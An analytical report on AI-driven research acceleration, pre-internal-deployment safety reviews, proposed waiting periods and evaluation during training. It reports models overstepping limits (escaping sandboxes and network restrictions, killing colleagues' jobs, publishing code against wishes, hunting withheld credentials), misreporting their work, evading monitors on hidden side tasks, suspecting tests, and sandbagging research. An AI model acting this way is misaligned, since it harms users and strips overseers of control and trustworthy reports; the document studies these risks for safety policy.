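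Readers can't check the attribution to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, say which ones depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain.

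Outsiders therefore have to rely on an AECI chart, a guess of 80% and METR's word. METR has some credibility here because it had criticised Anthropic's case in May and had no financial stake in the answer. Its conclusion also went against some earlier expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

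Staff reports seem to agree with METR, but they are weak support. Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally report working about 12 times as fast with internal models, close to the tenfold speedup that doubling progress would require. But Cotra derived the tenfold figure by assuming that progress had doubled, using a model whose inputs could easily be off by a factor of two. Staff also reported a fourfold gain in the spring, when Redwood Research thought the true figure was nearer 1.5.

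### How unreleased models changed the estimate

The internal models matter because they are the most recent on METR's chart. They raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an Anthropic system card for one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9, or from roughly 26 AECI points a year to 29. This change is small compared with the width of METR's 95% interval.

The internal models did more to show what kind of change had taken place. The public models' scores alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of about 15 points a year. Three months after such a jump, the old rate would have added 3.8 points and the new one 7.3, a difference that is easy to miss when individual scores have wide error bars. After five months the difference is 5.7 points. Employees get models about two months before the public on average, so internal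 scores make it possible to tell a single jump from a faster rate about two months sooner.

Outside estimates based on public releases also missed the same two months. An analyst could have analyzed the public data correctly and still concluded that nothing had changed since April. However, there are few internal models, and dprkay was able to fit the chart with both a jump and a smaller rise in the rate.

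### The August risk report and the early-warning threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished text METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

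The wording matters because the company's threshold is a doubling. Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026 as having two conditions. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. The estimate is 1.97, with an uncertainty of several tenths on either side, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the company was above or below the threshold.

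In its review of the August report, METR judged the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July to be low but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence too thin. In November, it had far more evidence and thought the company might be wrong about the threshold.

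Cotra goes further, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference may come from how strictly each reads the second condition. A doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI falls just short if AI must account for the whole doubling, but is enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause.

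The August report also described an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appeared more powerful than the company's best public model and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. In May, METR could rely on the public's experience with Opus 4.6. The public will have no experience with Model 2, so any judgment about it depends on Anthropic's own tests, its employees and any outsiders it gives access to.

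### When high scores overstate usefulness

Tests and public data can miss what employees can do with a model, but tests can also overstate it. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of Anthropic's research tasks and still wrote a tutorial full of mistakes. The tasks had clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing and notice when a result is wrong. The doubling METR found also applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it's unclear how far it extends to messier work.

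Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos Preview show a similar contrast. In one test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. Human specialists had two to three hours for the same task, and the model's average score beat at least three quarters of them on both parts. But experts who tested the model on longer, open-ended problems found it strong at combining published research from different fields and weak when a problem needed a new approach. It tended to over-engineer its experiments and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

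Anthropic also had biology PhD graduates use the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts consistently wrote largely feasible plans. Someone who had seen only the sequence scores would probably have expected the graduates to do better. The comparison is rough, though, because the tasks differ greatly and the planning trial used an earlier snapshot of the model.

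In AI research, the model's best outside result came from the unpublished machine learning problem on which it rediscovered four of the five insights. That problem had a limited scope, fairly quick feedback and a clear signal of success, which may make it easier to automate than most research. The researchers who designed it still found the model significantly more useful for real work, so the high score reflected some real improvement. But a doubling in how fast the models' AECI scores rise does not necessarily mean that their work becomes twice as valuable each year.

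## Reviews and waiting periods before internal use

A company can learn a great deal about a new model from employees who use it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to carry out some safety checks before employees started using new models. Anthropic's first check lasted 24 hours and missed the most worrying behaviour that staff later saw. Researchers and commentators have since proposed waits of ten days to nine months, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

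### Why tests before release can come too late

A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers' safety policies treated models too much like products whose main danger is to the buyer. Crash-testing cars before they are sold works, for example, because a car that never leaves the factory hurts almost nobody.

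Before a model is released, someone could steal its weights, or an employee could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. A test just before release does little to prevent theft. If staff have already used the model for months, the test also comes too late to prevent misuse by employees or harm by the model itself.

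METR recommended that developers, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still supported testing before release. It also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to avoid building models they couldn't handle safely. A company can stop using a model immediately, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist.

Even a test before internal use can come late, because a model already acts on computer systems during training. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around the network restrictions in its training environment in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the internet access to download data that made the assigned task easier.

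### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a model snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could go straight into coding tools that let them act with little supervision. Anthropic added a further step for Mythos Preview because the model had improved so much during training.

Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of Claude Code and its other agentic tools for 24 hours, during which only a small testing group had access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. One was a larger version of Anthropic's automated audit, in which one AI model puts another through simulated scenarios. The team also ran this audit while adjusting the tested model's internal activity to make the model less likely to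 suspect it was being tested.

The team also gave the model a week of real requests from employees' coding sessions and checked whether it underperformed on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to persuade it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the combined findings before lifting the block.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It also tended to misrepresent its work, for instance by reporting steps it hadn't carried out or submitting proofs it knew were wrong. Learning this after one day is useful because employees then know to check the model's reports, and the company knows that its monitors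 may catch less than before.

### What the review missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use, when early versions sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs on the server, including other people's. Another version published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. Others searched for login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. Anthropic admits it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first let employees use them. It called the surprise "a concerning precedent".

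Anthropic's later review of the exercise gives several reasons for the failure. The automated auditor has trouble simulating very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it required many transcripts. A small testing group couldn't reproduce the variety of everyday use. The deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic also wished it had rehearsed the tests on an even earlier snapshot, to find any faults in them before the timed exercise began.

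The risk also depended on how employees used the model. Every version of Mythos Preview that staff used appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of its decisions alone. But employees found it more reliable, so they gave it more access and checked on it less often. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. A test before launch can measure how a model tends to behave, but the company still has to guess how much freedom staff will give it a month later.

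Anthropic judged the review worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools employees actually use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company has since delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The article gives no reason for the delay, so it is unclear whether a similar review took place. OpenAI took a comparable step in September with its blocking alignment evaluation for GPT‑6 Astra.

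A fault can recur in the next model even if the developer found it early. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a separate test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failures of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described both faults. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these incidents are weak evidence about everyday use.

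### What a day of testing can reveal

A day is long enough to find common faults but far too short to rule out rare ones. If a behaviour appears in a share p of transcripts, the chance that k independent transcripts include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for repeated attempts.

Anthropic's standard automated audit consists of 2,300 sessions per model. The table shows the chance that 2,300 transcripts include a behaviour, and how many transcripts are needed for a 95% chance.

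| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 3 million |

These rates are realistic. Monitoring of internal use found attempts to bypass restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than 1 in a million Claude Code transcripts. Testers can do better than the table suggests if they choose scenarios that provoke bad behaviour, as the audit does, but they have to guess which scenarios will. With thousands of employees each sending many requests a day, even a one-in-a-million event will soon occur.

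Long tasks are harder to fit into a review period. A job that takes the model 14 hours leaves time for only one attempt and a hurried reading of the transcript. Long tasks can also reveal behaviour that shorter tests miss. In one case that OpenAI describes, a model worked for an hour before it found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then used that weakness to upload its work to GitHub, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI concludes that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because each action may look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful.

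Groups of agents need still longer tests. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, so a one-day test would have covered about a quarter of the run. Agents that exchange messages may also behave differently from a single agent, and an agent with persistent memory may behave differently after a month of taking notes.

A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The company thought this rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably full picture of the model. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment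 evaluation in 96% of cases.

The 29% and 96% figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. But Anthropic's reassurance about the 29% doesn't apply at 96%, because there are hardly any cases where the model didn't suspect a test to use for comparison. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence. Running the same tests for more days wouldn't help. Anthropic's steered audit and its replay of real requests are better approaches, though a replay presumably stops working once the new model does something the old one didn't and the recorded results no longer fit.

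### Proposals for a longer wait

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post, proposes a wait for each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it could use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that involve long tasks, memory or swarms of agents.

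The rule would apply to a whole model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, though annawang does not specify how large it would be.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November, calls for legislation that would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security staff may still use the model during those two weeks, according to *AI: Dario's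 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed the longest wait. Its proposal would allow AI research only with models that a company had finished training at least nine months earlier. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe their ideas for domestic regulation as tentative and the product of less than a week's work.

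By contrast, the rules that Patel and Brinton propose depend on public release.

| Proposal | What starts the clock | What the company may not do | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| annawang | Filing a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor | Use it internally except for safety testing | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Amodei, for legislation | Training of a significantly more capable model | Use it to improve future frontier models | 60 to 90 days at first |
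| Anthropic's voluntary version | Training of a model that advances the frontier | Use it for research on making future models more capable | 14 days |
| Lifland and colleagues | Training | Use it for AI research | 9 months |
| Patel | Public release | Use it to build its successor | At least 90 days |
| Brinton | Public release | Use it for research before release | No fixed wait |

An employee who gives the payroll repair to a new model on its first day would break annawang's rule but none of the others. A general ban narrows the timing gap for everyone by giving evaluators time to catch up before ordinary staff depend on the model. A ban on using the model for AI research slows the cycle in which models improve their successors, but employees in other jobs can still use the model before its tests are finished, and they could still encounter the reckless behaviour that Anthropic saw.

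The starting point of the wait also matters, because developers may keep training a model while staff use it, and "after training" could then mean several dates. A fingerprint of the weights is more precise because any change to them produces a new one. Under a strict version of annawang's rule, even a tiny update would start a new wait. annawang also mentions a looser option, starting the wait from any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one in use. The developer would then have to show that the two are similar, as OpenAI had to argue that its results for a near-final o1 still applied to the released model.

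Fourteen days is also short for testing. It contains ten working days, half of what is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the AEF‑1 standard, which says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for that much testing and for repeating failed tests, if evaluators have access from the start.

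### Mythos Preview under a 90-day wait

If a rule had required a 90-day wait starting on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic first gave staff access to Mythos Preview, the wait would have ended on 25 May. That is 48 days after Anthropic announced the model and published its system card.

Under annawang's rule, only safety testers could have used that version before 25 May. Employees couldn't have given it ordinary work, so it couldn't have leaked their code or shut down their colleagues' jobs. Anthropic would also have lost most of the card's evidence from everyday use, including the reports that led the company to change the model's training. Each later snapshot would have had its own wait, so staff would have received the final one after 25 May.

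As worded, the rule restricts only internal use. Anthropic could have given the model to its outside partners in April while its own engineers waited until late May. That would be an odd result for a rule intended to make testing safer, though people worried mainly about AI research done out of public view might welcome it.

Amodei's proposal would have let engineers use the model for other work throughout the wait, but not to improve future models. With a 60-day wait, that restriction would have ended on 25 April. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, it would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A nine-month wait would have lasted until 24 November.

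Patel's waiting period would never have started for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic didn't release it to the public. But Patel suggests that the public release of Fable, a related model, could allow internal research with Mythos. For the versions released in June, that research would have had to wait until September.

### How much a wait slows progress

A waiting period delays AI research by much less than its critics and supporters might expect, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland (2026) published the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

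| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The first two columns are Lifland's median estimates and the last is from Gould and Bostock. A dash marks a combination with no figure. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high and generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

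Anthropic's recent rate of progress, 29 AECI points a year, helps explain why the effect is small. At that rate, a 14-day-old model is about 1.1 points behind the newest one, a 60-day-old model is 4.8 points behind, and a nine-month-old model is nearly 22 points behind. A 60-day wait would therefore put the company's researchers about as far behind the newest model as the public was, on average, between February and September 2026. Capability rises in jumps as new models arrive, so the gap on a given day could be much larger or smaller.

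Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time the 14-day wait would gain. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where nobody can stop the AI, and all progress stops during each wait, Anthropic gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. The assumption that all progress stops is far too favourable to the policy, so the actual gain would be even smaller.

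Amodei hopes that slowing down might give "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. By these estimates, neither version of the wait would add that much time alone. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but in Lifland's modelling this delays critical capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

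Limits on computing power may slow AI progress more than a testing period would. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They call the estimate rough. Such a cap alone would not ensure that anyone tests a model before staff use it, so it complements a testing period more than it replaces one.

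### Arguments against waiting

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A law covering every US developer would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic rivals, which is presumably why Anthropic adopted 14 days by itself but proposes 60 to 90 for the whole industry. Häggström rejects this reasoning about competition and argues that a company at risk of destroying the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do.

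A US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. If a 60-day wait delayed American superintelligence by four months without slowing China, it would use up between a third and two thirds of a US lead of six to twelve months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI systems do more of the research, more computing power will mean more researchers and more experiments. The argument is less reassuring if export controls fail or if China pools its computing power and the US doesn't, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

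Slower US progress would also slow China somewhat because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses Amodei's answer in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a 60-day wait, but it is harder to be confident about nine months because Gould and Bostock's results don't cover a wait that long.

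Waiting could also slow the discovery and repair of faults, as the Mythos Preview case suggests. Most of the proposals address this through exemptions. annawang would allow unlimited safety testing and, in an emergency, let the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as when a corrected model could counter a harmful one already causing damage. Anthropic's exemption for security work also has practical value. The company says it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and according to Parekh, its models found a large share of them.

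These exemptions need careful limits. If a model cheats on its training tasks and researchers use a newer model to repair the scoring, they are doing safety work, but the repair probably also makes the next model more capable. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run began as an evaluation and produced a famous proof. Without an outside auditor, a company could describe a lot of useful work as testing.

A waiting period could reduce testing if the company had to stop training whenever it submitted a checkpoint, because it would then have a reason to submit fewer. New methods would also accumulate during the pause and could produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. annawang's proposal therefore allows training to continue during the wait. Evaluators would keep receiving new checkpoints, but the model in training would be stronger than the one staff could use, and METR's concerns about theft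 and misbehaviour during training would still apply.

The last objection, which applies only to rules that require public release, is that some models may be too dangerous to release because a determined user could trick them into helping with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public certainly shouldn't let the model build its successor, and compares doing so to keeping a dangerous dog out of the park but leaving it alone with a baby. Companies could still take time to build safeguards before release, and public versions could refuse to help with frontier AI research.

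Patel's argument is persuasive for models that might act against their developer. If monitors can't detect a model sabotaging research, the company shouldn't rely on that model for research. Misuse by people is different, because a company can vet a few thousand employees but not the public. A model could be trustworthy with honest users and still give dangerous help to a skilled attacker. In that case, a strict release requirement would force the company either to take a serious risk or to leave the model out of its research.

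*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 note from the AI Futures Project, accepts part of this objection. It finds that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term and has unclear effects over the next few years. Release also helps competitors speed up their own AI research, which the note calls plausibly the biggest downside of releasing. It tentatively recommends that companies and governments not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. Otherwise the public falls further behind what the companies are building and has less chance to understand or respond to it.

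By that standard, some recent measures could make matters worse. The new safety requirements that OpenAI described to Axios could slow its releases. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse, but its researchers must wait only 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

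## Evaluation during the training run

A waiting period gives testers time after a model is ready. If a developer also tests during training, it can have results before employees ask for access, and it can change the training if a dangerous ability appears. Early safety frameworks scheduled these tests by the amount of computing power used, which could leave half or more of a training run without a test. Frequent automated tests cost little compared with training. It is harder to tell a small gain from chance and to run the tests safely. In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems while companies were testing them.

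### From checkpoint to decision

The procedure starts when the developer saves a checkpoint. Engineers record a fingerprint of the weights to identify which version the results describe, and give the testing team a copy of the model. The team runs quick automated tests, which take hours. If a score reaches a warning level the company set in advance, specialists try to elicit stronger performance with larger token budgets, better tools and a helpful-only copy. They also compare the scores with a forecast made before the test. A score far above the forecast deserves the same follow-up even if it is below the warning level. Someone with authority over the training run then decides whether to continue, restrict the model or stop.

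The table gives a rough idea of what each step would take.

| Step | Staff | Computing power | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the checkpoint | An engineer, to automate it once | Storage | Testers may copy the weights |
| Quick tests | A few people to maintain the tests and look into odd results | Hundreds or thousands of short runs | Testers need no permission from the training team |
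| Stronger elicitation | Specialists in hacking, biology or AI research, for days | Long runs and brief fine-tuning | Testers may make and use a helpful-only copy |
| Comparison with a forecast | A forecaster who doesn't train the model | Small training runs, done beforehand | The forecaster may see training plans |
| Decision | Safety and security leaders and an executive | Idle chips if training stops | They may limit access or halt the run |

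Most evaluation during the run need not slow training, because the team can test a copy of the model while the main run continues. Pausing training for three days would add 2.5% to a 120-day run.

The decision is the hardest step to secure in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and nine for halting its deployment. OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls during development and further safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to deploy it. A team that tests only before release would learn that a model had reached Critical too late to apply the safeguards required during development.

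The warning level has to be low enough to leave time for a response. Let T be the score at which the company needs stronger safeguards, g the most the score could rise in a day, w the number of days between tests, e the days it takes to get results, and E the amount that stronger elicitation usually adds to a quick test. Then:

Warning level = T − g(w + e) − E

In an invented example, T is 80, the score could rise by half a point a day, and stronger elicitation adds 5 points. The developer tests every 10 days and waits 5 days for results, so the score could rise 7.5 points before the next results arrive. The warning level is therefore 80 − 7.5 − 5 = 67.5. On day 60, a checkpoint scores 70 on the quick tests, and specialists then raise its score to 76. It could reach 80 in 8 days, but the next results are 15 days away, so the developer should tighten access and security now, or pause the run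 until it has done so.

If the same developer tested only every 90 days, the warning level would fall to 27.5. Nearly every frontier model would then set off the alarm, so staff would soon learn to ignore it.

### Schedules tied to computing power

Early safety frameworks mostly scheduled tests by effective compute. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It also required one every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for evaluations after every more-than-twofold rise and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a target of an evaluation at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

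Anthropic's first policy also included a buffer. A model was supposed to trigger the warning tests at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before it reached the dangerous level, so that training could continue while testers worked. Suppose a run uses computing power at a constant rate and testers first evaluate the model on day 30. Compute reaches four times the day-30 level on day 120, when the second evaluation starts, and six times that level on day 180. The testers would have 60 days to finish the second evaluation.

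The weakness of such a schedule is at the end of the run. Suppose a run lasts L days at a constant rate, and the rule requires a test whenever total compute is r times what it was at the last one. After a test on day t, the next is due on day rt. If rt falls just after the end of the run, t is just over L/r, and the time without a scheduled test is nearly

L − L/r = L(1 − 1/r)

In a 120-day run, up to 60 days can pass without a test under a doubling rule, 90 under a fourfold rule and 100 under a sixfold rule. The gap would typically be shorter. If the end of the run is equally likely to fall anywhere between two trigger points on a logarithmic scale, the average share of the run without a test is 1 − (1 − 1/r)/ln r for an r-fold rule.

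| Rule | Longest time without a scheduled test | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every doubling | 60 days | 33 days |
| Every fourfold rise | 90 days | 55 days |
| Every sixfold rise | 100 days | 64 days |

The rule therefore schedules many tests early in the run, when the model can do little, and few near the end, when employees start asking for it. Leaving no more than 10 days untested at the end of a 120-day run would require an r of about 1.09. Testing every 10 days would be simpler.

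A fourfold rule can also require no test during a run, as when the new model uses only three times as much effective compute as the company's previous model, which was the last one tested. The calendar clauses would have helped only a little, since three months is most of a 120-day run. Developers could, however, test more often than these schedules required, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 throughout training.

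Later versions moved away from fixed multiples, though the October 2024 version kept the fourfold rule. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because, Anthropic explained, the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Under the third version, which came into use in 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports regularly. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the release of a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report also triggers a duty to explain how that model changes the analysis.

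OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, has no doubling rule. It applies to new frontier models that the company plans to deploy externally, and to agents used only internally if they substantially extend what its systems can do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced the sixfold rule with regular testing and an "alert threshold", which, like the warning level above, is meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, also covers large internal deployments for some risks in AI research.

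METR found in December 2025 that nine of the 12 policies addressed how often to evaluate; those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not. The newer wording fits the risks better than a compute multiple, but it is harder to enforce because the company mostly decides whether a gain is "significant" or "substantial". An outsider with access to the records could have checked whether a company tested at a fourfold rise in compute.

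### Changes that need their own triggers

Post-training can greatly increase a model's capabilities, as METR found with GPT‑4, while adding fairly little to its total compute. If it adds a fifth to the compute of a run, the total rises by a factor of 1.2, well short of any of the old triggers. A new scaffold or a larger token budget adds no training compute, but can matter as much as a new model on some tasks.

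A developer therefore needs to choose events that trigger an evaluation. The start of reinforcement learning is an obvious one, and tests should follow every week or two until it ends. The developer should also test again when it introduces a new type of training task, extends the context, or gives the model tools or budgets beyond those in the last evaluation. The start of internal use should also trigger an evaluation, because employees may introduce all these changes at once.

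The intervals between evaluations have to be short. OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes agents four days after it began training their model, and moved them to a version with more training during the run. A quarterly evaluation would probably have missed the whole project. Automatic tests at launch and at the change of version could have covered both versions, at least for abilities that quick tests can measure.

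Legal trigger points, such as those tied to release, come on top of these and don't replace them.

### Testing a model that cannot yet follow instructions

During pretraining, a model only learns to continue text. If a tester gives such a checkpoint a description of the payroll fault, it may write another complaint in the same style instead of repairing the program. Its score of zero would then be weak evidence of how much it knows about programming.

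The easiest remedy is to put several worked examples in the prompt, so that the model naturally continues with a repair. This works for short questions but poorly for tasks that need tools and many steps. A better method is to copy the checkpoint and fine-tune the copy briefly on instructions and answers. The main run continues unchanged, and the testers discard the copy when they finish.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run also tend to look weaker than they need to, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and this noticeably improves the model. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) showed that a run with a constant step size can get this improvement at any point from a short phase of shrinking steps. Testers can apply such a phase to their copy of the checkpoint before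 fine-tuning it.

The main evidence that brief fine-tuning can bring out an ability comes from models deliberately trained to hide one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. Training on one locked skill sometimes unlocked others, even those behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no good demonstrations.

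An unfinished checkpoint may have a skill that ordinary prompts don't bring out, much like a model that hides its abilities, although the checkpoint isn't hiding anything. The elicitation method was less reliable without good demonstrations. This is a serious limit for dangerous abilities, since a model may eventually surpass the experts who would write the demonstrations.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods, using models whose abilities were harder to unlock. Better prompts were enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning worked for the most resistant models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) led by UK AISI, one team hid models' abilities and another looked for them. Training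 on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance, while prompting was unreliable. However, the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging.

That last result matters for unfinished checkpoints because fine-tuning can raise a model's score either by bringing out an existing skill or by teaching a new one. Testers can make the second less likely by using few examples and scoring the model on types of task that the examples don't cover. They can also give the same training to an older, weaker model and see how much it improves. The distinction sometimes doesn't matter for a safety decision, because if fifty examples are enough to teach a dangerous skill, someone who stole the weights could teach it too.

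Brief fine-tuning works least well for long tasks. It can teach a checkpoint to use a tool, but probably not to keep working sensibly for ten hours, which models learn largely through extended reinforcement learning. The closest substitute would be a shortened version of the company's own post-training, which costs more and takes days.

### Forecasting the next checkpoint

Testers who forecast a model's results can recognise when a result is unexpected. Some results can be predicted from smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT‑4's final pretraining loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But some abilities stay near zero in small models and rise quickly in larger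 ones, so testers cannot forecast them by extending an early trend.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results and used it to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

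This method suits tests during training because each checkpoint can serve as the small model for predicting the next. A fourfold range covers most of a run. If training uses compute at a constant rate, a prediction made on day 30 would reach day 120. But Snell and colleagues tested standard language, mathematics and programming benchmarks, and abilities that depend on long reinforcement learning may not follow the same curve.

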